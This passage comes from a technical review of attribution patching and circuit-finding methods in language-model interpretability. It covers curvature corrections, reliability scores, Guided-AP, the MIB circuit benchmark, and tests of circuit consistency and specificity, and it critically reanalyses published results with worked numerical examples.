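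Another assumption is that a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoders' remaining error back as a constant, so the replacement model's output matches the original's on the prompt under study. This match is little evidence that the two models respond to a change in the same way. Suppose an MLP computes a², and two possible transcoders compute a and 0.5a. At a = 1, their error terms are 0 and 0.5, and adding these makes all three outputs equal to 1. If a changes to 2 and the error terms stay fixed, the MLP outputs 4, while the corrected transcoders output 2 and 1.5.

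The third is that removing a feature from the original model would have the effect shown in the graph. This depends on the other two, and a researcher can test it directly by subtracting the feature's contribution in the original model, recomputing attention and normalisation, and measuring the change.

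## Predicting and correcting the error

A different backward rule gives a different estimate, but doesn't show how far that estimate is from the exact effect. Researchers have measured this error by computing second derivatives and by patching a few components exactly.

### The curvature correction

Subtracting the attribution patching score from the exact effect leaves

E = Δ − δ·∇M(a) = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ,

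where Φ contains all the higher-order terms. Zhang and Wang bound Φ by assuming that the Hessian changes at a limited rate along the patch. If L is that limit, then |Φ| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6, so halving a patch cuts the bound to an eighth.

They correct the score by adding the curvature term, which they compute without building the full Hessian:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), keeping the record of that calculation so that a second backward pass can differentiate it.
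2. Hold δ constant and differentiate the number g·δ with respect to a. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hδ.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to g·δ.

This correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes. For M = a² and a patch that changes a from 1 to 3, the correction adds 4 to the first-order estimate of 4, giving the exact effect of 8.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps. At each starting point a + kδ/K, for k from 0 to K − 1, they compute a gradient g_k and a product H_kδ. The estimate is

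Σ [g_k·δ/K + δᵀH_kδ/(2K²)].

The bound on the error falls in proportion to 1/K², while the number of passes grows in proportion to K.

### The reliability score

The reliability score is the size of the curvature correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ·∇M(a)|.

A score of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by 10%. At a score of 1, it would double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The table shows the score and both corrections for the sigmoid that gives a head's attention weight on one position.

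| Attention score | Exact change in weight | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 | −0.488 | 3.0 |
| 0 → 6 | +0.498 | +1.500 | +1.500 | +0.508 | 0 |
| 2 → 8 | +0.119 | +0.630 | −0.809 | +0.097 | 2.3 |

The reliability score can miss a large error because it uses the curvature at the starting point only. A sigmoid has zero curvature at 0, so the patch from 0 to 6 gets a perfect score even though the estimate is three times too large. For the patch from 2 to 8, the score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but the one-step correction overshoots and gives the wrong sign. Five steps work well in all three cases.

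Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates had a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. About 16% of all components therefore had large errors, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely as a random one to have a large error.

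The score was much better at detecting errors in components with larger patches. Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by patch size, and the area under the ROC curve was above 0.97 in all but the quarter with the smallest patches. For the full Pythia-410M sample, the area was 0.70.

They propose using the score to decide which components to correct. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But computing the score already requires δᵀHδ, the only new quantity in the one-step correction, so a researcher who has scored a component can correct it without another pass. The 28% figure seems to leave out the computation needed for scoring. The score is more useful for choosing which components should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

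Attribution patching ranks head 4.11 in GPT-2 small too low: its first-order estimate is 0.174, while the exact effect is 0.765. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the one-step correction raises it only to 0.404.

### Accuracy on language tasks

Zhang and Wang evaluated the corrections on 14 combinations of model and task, using the log probability of the correct token as the metric. As before, the error is for the five most important heads and is given as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They swapped the names in the prompt for the indirect-object task and replaced one token with a random one for factual completion. The table also includes integrated gradients (IG) along each head's own path.

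| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
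| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

These improvements are smaller than the 72–90% that Zhang and Wang claim in their text for a single step on attention heads. One step reduced the error by 34% for GPT-2 small and 57% for Llama on indirect objects, but by only 5% for Llama on facts. For Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error on indirect objects. The 72–90% range matches a separate analysis of the median error across all heads and prompts, most of which have small effects. Of the 14 combinations, only Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task had a one-step reduction as large as claimed, with the error falling by 92%, from 7.41% to 0.62%. Zhang and Wang say in a footnote to the same results that Gemma's tokenizer is incompatible with that task.

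The errors that remain on the factual task are hard to explain as approximation error. IG along one component's path equals the exact effect if it uses enough points, yet its error is 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. The five-step correction approximates the same integral in a different way and has almost the same error. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, increasing the number of IG points from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. These results suggest that the estimates and the reference measurements differ in some other way, such as in what they patch or how they average over prompts. If so, part of attribution patching's reported error on these tasks does not come from its linear approximation.

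### The cost of second derivatives

A separate Hessian-vector product for each component takes more computation than patching the component exactly, which needs only one forward pass. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of this gap arose because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

Zhang and Wang present the correction as the only second-order method that is practical for models of 8 billion parameters or more. They estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task, assuming a separate path for every head. With ten points per path, Llama's 1,024 heads need 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A joint path for all the heads needs only ten, but it estimates a different quantity. By their count, the five-step correction needs as many backward passes per head as ten-point IG, and they ran it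 on the same models. They also patched the heads exactly to obtain the reference effects.

They attribute their method's speed to batching. They compute one Hessian-vector product using the patch directions of all the heads together, then take each head's correction from its own entries in the result. But those entries also contain the head's cross terms with every other head. For M = 2a + ab, with both activations going from 1 to 0, attribution patching gives the exact single effects of −3 and −1, so the right correction is zero. The batched calculation instead adds 0.5 to each, giving −2.5 and −0.5, the same scores as IG along the joint path. If the published scores were computed this way, they include interactions that patching one head at a time excludes.

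Random signs can remove the cross terms on average. Zhang and colleagues multiply each patch direction by +1 or −1 at random, compute the product, and average over many draws. This turns the cross terms into noise. For the median head, the noise in a single draw was 77 times the head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B were included on the indirect-object task. Reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 draws on one prompt, whereas patching every head exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

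### Local and downstream nonlinearity

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from later parts of the network. For a head's output, this is true by definition, because every operation that can make M nonlinear comes after the patch. Similarly, the softmax comes after the query, and an MLP's activation function comes after the neuron's input. The claim is informative only if "local" means the next operation, and in that case their own results for neurons contradict it.

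In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Zhang and Wang sampled different numbers of neurons for some of these measurements, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the operation immediately after the patch causes most of the error. Correcting the pre-activation score in Pythia-410M with a Hessian-vector product left an error of 11.7%, so scoring neurons after the activation function was more accurate, and it requires no second derivatives.

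As evidence against local corrections, they report that using the activation function's second derivative alone gave errors above 750%. But the formula they used, ½f″(z)δ², again omits M′(a), which the ordinary backward pass already provides.

AtP\* is missing from the main comparison, but Zhang and Wang reimplemented it for a smaller test on Pythia-410M. It reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. This is weak evidence about the original method, because the test used head outputs, to which AtP\*'s softmax correction does not apply. Their GradDrop also seems to differ from the original, since they describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes and list no extra computation for it.

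### Verifying the top-ranked components

Kramár and colleagues use the term verification for running activation patching on the top-ranked components. Verification corrects overestimates but can miss important components whose estimated effects are very small.

To bound the effects of the components that verification leaves out, they use subsampling, the random-set method from their comparison:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, such as the top 1,024.
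2. Patch many random sets, in which each component appears with a small probability p.
3. For each remaining component n, subtract the average effect of the sets without n from the average effect of the sets with n. Call the difference d_n and its standard error s_n.
4. For a threshold θ, test the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ, using the statistic (θ − |d_n|)/s_n.
5. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining component.

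Suppose d_n is 0.02 and its standard error s_n is 0.01 for the component that is hardest to rule out. With many samples, the 99% upper bound is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patches. The bound needs no adjustment for the number of components, because it falls below a value θ only if every component's test rejects an effect of θ or more. If a missed component has an effect of θ, the bound can fall below θ only if that component's own test wrongly rejects.

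The method takes relatively little compute on a dataset because each random set needs only one prompt pair, whereas verification patches each component on every pair. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues compared the bounds with the exact effects of components outside the top 1,024. For a single prompt pair, the bound detected the largest missed component reasonably early. For a dataset with no large missed component, the bound tightened steadily as they added samples.

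The guarantee depends on the effects being roughly additive and normally distributed. If a component has an effect of 0.3 but its interactions with all the others sum to −10, then with p = 0.03 the expected difference d_n is 0.3 − 0.03 × 10 = 0, so the bound could miss the component. Even a correct bound covers only single patches, so it would not reveal two redundant components that matter only when patched together.

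### Learning the error from exact patches

An exact patch also reveals the error in the estimate it replaces. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these errors to correct the estimates for components it has not patched. It relies on two patterns. Many errors on one prompt have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

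On a single prompt, Guided-AP works on one layer's neurons at a time:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of these 64 neurons.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all remaining neurons.

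Using the median prevents a few large errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.196, and correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse. The sample also needs to include neurons with small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

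Compared with spending the same runtime on more verification, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error by 17–26% across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B and by 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where its 256 exact patches covered 1% of a layer's neurons. A separate comparison on Gemma-2-9B included the derivative methods. The errors below are summed over all 14,336 neurons in a layer and given as a percentage of the summed exact effects.

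| Method | Error, indirect objects | Seconds per layer | Error, facts | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Verification with Guided-AP's runtime | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 | 1.757% | 169.15 |
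| IG with eight points for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 147.10 | 1.757% | 146.56 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.230% | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. This is strong evidence against using curvature corrections one component at a time, at least for neurons.

Guided-AP's gains are modest in absolute terms because ordinary attribution patching was already accurate here. The errors also only tend to share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of them had the same sign in 43–51% of the combinations of prompt and layer. The correction adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which leaves their signed order unchanged, so it improves the sizes of the estimates but does little to help find a missed component. Guided-AP and plain verification both found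 nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component when estimating averages over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, correcting only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the error of the averages by 75%, and correcting 18% in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it by 79%.

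The result did not carry over to other tasks. For indirect objects, the correction increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and did not help in Qwen3-8B. For subject-verb agreement, neither model showed a statistically clear improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest. For example, suppose a head's error is −1 on 10% of prompts and zero on the rest, for an average of −0.1. If researchers calibrate the correction only on the prompts with an error of −1, it changes the average from −0.1 to 0.9.

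Calibration also takes time. Zhang and colleagues project that the correction makes up for this time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where it helps. For 100 prompts, verification was better in every setting.

### Uncorrelated estimates in a robot model

Exact checks matter most when a researcher applies attribution patching to a new kind of model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimates with exact effects in two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which was not statistically different from zero.

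Both models generate actions by starting from random noise and predicting a velocity that moves it towards a suitable action. The metric was the squared error of that velocity. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or swapping "left" and "right", and then restored the clean output of one attention layer at a time. The large size of these patches does not explain the failure on its own, because the patches in GR00T N1.7 were also large.

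Attribution patching made its worst errors in π0.5 on instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, it predicted that restoring the clean activation would raise the squared error by 0.0002 to 0.0013, but exact patching lowered it by 0.05 to 0.35. Excluding these instructions raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.097, so the two methods also disagreed on other instructions.

The curvature of the squared-error metric can't explain why the exact effects were so far below the estimates. A squared error curves upwards, so if everything between the patch and the predicted velocity were linear, the exact effect could never be lower than the first-order estimate. If both measurements used the same inputs and noise, some of the error must therefore come from nonlinear operations inside π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect, but did not test for one. They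 ran each model at its released numerical precision, so rounding errors in the gradients are another possible cause.

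## Whether more accurate scores find better circuits

Researchers use attribution scores to estimate the size of each component's effect, to rank components, and to choose a set that preserves a behaviour when everything else is patched. A change to the scoring method that improves one of these uses can make another worse. For example, suppose the metric is M = max(a, b/2) + 0.4c, where the activations a, b and c are each 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and a researcher denoises them one at a time.

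| | Exact effect | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Average error | 0 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| M with only the top two components clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Estimate 1 halves every effect but ranks the components correctly. Estimate 2 has much smaller errors but ranks c above b. That mistake produces a better two-component circuit than the exact effects do, because b adds nothing once a is clean.

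### A benchmark for circuits

Circuits are hard to compare because researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. In case studies of three published circuits, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes to the procedure often change the score significantly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed one procedure as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks, each with counterfactual prompts chosen in advance:

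- **Indirect objects:** the counterfactual replaces the second mention of the giver with a third name, as in the Michael and Jessica pair.
- **Arithmetic:** addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice:** synthetic questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt.
- **Science questions:** multiple-choice questions at grade-school level from the ARC dataset, split into an easy and a challenge set.

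The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Not every model suits every task, so there are 12 model-task combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately.

To test a circuit C, the benchmark keeps C clean and patches everything else. Its faithfulness is

f(C) = [M(C) − M(∅)] / [M(full) − M(∅)],

where M is the logit difference and M(∅) is its value with every component patched. If M is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 with everything patched and 2.5 for the circuit, then f is 3/4.

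Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that oppose the correct answer can raise f above 1.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and values of f above 1 count against the circuit.

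The same scores can produce different circuits for the CPR and CMD measures because the official evaluator, as Zhang and Wang describe it, keeps the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the highest absolute scores for CMD. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, so component circuits and edge circuits are on the same scale.

### Attribution methods on the benchmark

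The table gives CMD for some of the combinations. The first column instead gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for finding the edges of a known circuit, which Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement. A higher AUC is better.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
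| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
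| NAP-IG (components) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average. With addition and subtraction combined, its average CMD is 0.068, against 0.075 for plain EAP (lower is better). This small advantage comes entirely from Qwen on the indirect-object task. Without that setting, EAP does better, averaging 0.068 against 0.073 for EAP-IG.

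Component circuits do much worse than edge circuits. Mueller and colleagues point to how the benchmark measures circuit size. Including one component counts all its outgoing edges toward that size, whether or not the task needs them. Inaccurate gradients can't explain the gap, because a component's attribution patching score is the sum of the EAP scores of its outgoing edges.

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did much worse than EAP on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of patching each edge alone may not predict the effect of patching many together. The second reason applies equally to EAP, which estimates the same single-edge effects, so it doesn't explain why EAP did so much better. Exact patching's AUC of 0.28 on Qwen is also suspicious, because the noise from using too few examples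 would pull the AUC towards 0.5 rather than well below it.

### More accurate edge scores

Zhang and Wang applied their curvature corrections separately to each edge in six of the benchmark's settings. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Setting | EAP | EAP-IG | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.11, 0.025 | 2.24, 0.025 |
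| Qwen, indirect objects | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.57, 0.018 | 1.76, 0.018 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 0.95, 0.060 | 1.33, 0.027 |
| Gemma, indirect objects | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 1.35, 0.051 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.80, 0.092 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma, ARC easy | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.76, 0.024 | 1.94, 0.017 |

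The five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings, which is the best evidence that more accurate scores for single edges lead to better circuits. The correction approximates the same single-edge effects that exact patching measures, yet its CMD for Qwen was 0.018 and 0.027, compared with 0.49 and 0.36 for exact patching. Too few examples or an implementation problem therefore probably distorted the exact-patching scores for Qwen.

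The exception is Gemma on the indirect-object task, where the five-step correction cut the error for the five most important heads from 16.5% to 6.6%, but the edge circuit's CMD worsened from 0.045 to 0.054. EAP-IG raised CPR but worsened CMD in all three Gemma settings.

On the indirect-object task with Qwen, EAP's scores gave an excellent CMD of 0.041 but a CPR of only 0.27, about what a random ordering would get. Perhaps EAP found the important edges but gave some of them the wrong sign, since only CPR depends on signs.

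Correcting each edge separately takes more compute than patching it exactly, so the corrected scores are mainly useful for testing whether accuracy matters.

### Finding the most important heads

Ranking errors matter most near the cut-off between the components a researcher keeps and those they discard. Zhang and Wang measured how many of the heads with the largest exact effects each method recovered on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

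| Heads kept | 10 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 80% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| One-step correction | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of this improvement comes from a single head, 4.11, which detects repeated tokens. Attribution patching ranks it 27th instead of 7th, and the correction moves it up to 12th. At cut-offs of 15, 20 and 26 heads, attribution patching misses exactly one head, which must be 4.11. The corrected ranking still leaves 4.11 out of the top 10, so the improvement at that cut-off comes from another head, although Zhang and Wang credit 4.11 with the improvement at every cut-off.

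The change barely affects Kendall's τ, a rank correlation over all 144 heads, which was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 70.1% of the top five heads, the one-step correction 72.5% and the five-step correction 83.2%. Integrated gradients with ten points along each head's own path recovered only 73.0%. Either ten points were too few, or the reference measurements again differ from the estimates in some other way.

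A correction can also make the sizes of the scores more accurate while making their ranking worse. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the one-step correction reduced the error for the top five heads. But NDCG for the top five, which measures how well a method orders the top components, fell from 1.00 to 0.87.

All of these tests use exact single-head effects as the reference, so they don't show whether the recovered heads would preserve the behaviour if everything else were patched.

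### Learning the order directly

Matryoshka Attribution learns an ordering of components instead of estimating single-patch effects. In September 2026, its edge version led the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. Arora and colleagues report that it averaged a CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and that its lead ranged from 46% to 343% depending on the model and task. On the public test set, the method also significantly outperformed every baseline they tuned, for both components and edges.

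A CPR of 5.6 doesn't mean that these circuits behave like the full model. Their CMD must be at least about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, because the average distance between f and 1 can't be smaller than the distance between the average of f and 1. The circuits strongly favour the correct answer, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. Arora and colleagues trained the method to maximise the logit difference, which CPR also rewards.

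They criticise CPR themselves, for two reasons:

- **The logit difference has no upper limit.** A very high f at some sizes can make up for a poor f at others.
- **Large circuits dominate the area.** The interval from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half of it. A random ordering gains about 0.25 there, simply because f rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

Circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for less than 1% of the area, yet researchers usually want to study circuits this small. For example, the greater-than circuit that ACDC found had 0.2% of the model's edges.

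As an alternative, Arora and colleagues propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit still ranks the original prompt's answer higher, averaged over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes. On the benchmark's grid, circuits of up to 1% of the edges account for a third of this score. Compactness can't exceed 1, but it doesn't reflect partial effects that leave the higher-ranked answer unchanged.

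Matryoshka Attribution's lead was less clear on compactness. It beat integrated gradients for some types of component and scored slightly lower for others. When Arora and colleagues trained it with more small budgets, it beat integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell somewhat. Two other mask-learning methods, trained at a single circuit size, had high CPR but lower compactness than attribution patching. Training separate masks for many sizes improved their overall performance, but they still did worse than Matryoshka Attribution on both measures and took about 50 times as much compute.

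### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass tests of faithfulness and still say little about how a model performs a particular task. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing them hurts that task more than others. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters:

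1. Score every component on each of 1,000 examples, using EAP-IG or RelP.
2. Keep the top 10% for each example.
3. Define the task's circuit as everything that appears in at least half of these sets.
4. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on new examples.

They did this for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. In the table, reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, given as the median over models and tasks. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy on a task falls when the researchers remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

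| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. But removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. The components found only in the addition circuit were also an exception, because they were clearly specific. When they were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

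The small number of MLP blocks explains part of the result. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. If two tasks' circuits each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, they would share at least 20, whatever the tasks were. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would also hurt its performance on almost any task.

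The test also sets activations to zero, which removes more than the matched patch whose effect EAP-IG and RelP estimate. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, but mean ablation has a similar mismatch with the scores.

The attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. At least one of the two methods must therefore be ranking components poorly. Exact patching could show which, and it is feasible at the component level because it requires only 234 patched runs per example on Gemma-2-2B.

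Arora and colleagues found that orderings learned for one arithmetic task often worked for another, possibly because related tasks share a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads 15.13 and 16.21 ranked highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months.

Inconsistency across examples is easier to reduce than a lack of specificity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

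### Gradients across paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* proposes Spectral Circuit Analysis, which looks for components that matter consistently without using corrupted prompts. It works with gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. Write several paraphrases of each example and average the gradient of the task's loss over them.
2. For each attention or MLP layer, stack the averages for all examples into a matrix. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the matrix's squared size.
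3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of parameters.
4. Multiply by the layer's consistency, which is 1 if the examples' gradients all point the same way and near 0 if they cancel out.

On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method roughly matched or outperformed EAP and its variants. The ten heads it ranked highest for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

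Without a second prompt, the method has the same limitation as gradient times input. For a linear map z = Wa, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product of ∇M(z) and a. Its norm is ‖∇M(z)‖·‖a‖, which depends on the activation a but not on the patch direction δ. The scores also have no sign, so they don't distinguish heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it.

The evaluation still needs corrupted prompts. It patches the highest-ranked parts and measures how quickly M moves away from its clean value. This tests whether removing the circuit does damage, whereas Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests whether the circuit works when everything else is patched. The two tests can give different results when components are redundant.

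### Inaccurate scores or the wrong criterion

Inaccurate scores explain some of the poor circuits, particularly at the level of whole components. Arora and colleagues compared different methods' rankings of components on the benchmark. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka Attribution, but their rankings of MLP blocks were clearly different. Exact patching, AttnLRP and the other mask-learning methods gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's.

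This matches Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' finding that, in GPT-2 small, attribution patching agreed closely with exact patching for attention outputs but poorly for MLP outputs. A better estimate for MLP blocks should therefore improve component circuits, but better estimates may matter less for other types of component. When the same researchers built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70M, RelP's were only about as faithful as those from integrated gradients.

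Matryoshka Attribution outperforms exact patching even though exact patching has no approximation error, so the gap comes from the criterion, not from accuracy. Measuring patches one at a time doesn't account for how components combine, and CPR also gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

The lack of specificity is also mainly a problem with the criterion. RelP's larger specificity gap suggests that the choice of score matters a little, but both methods found far more specific circuits among neurons than among components. Even the exact effect of a patch on one task contains no information about any other task, so a component that every task needs will rank highly for each of them, however accurate the score is. Finding a specific circuit requires a score that includes other tasks, such as the component's effect on one task minus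 its average effect on the rest. Li and Subramani leave designing such a method to future work.
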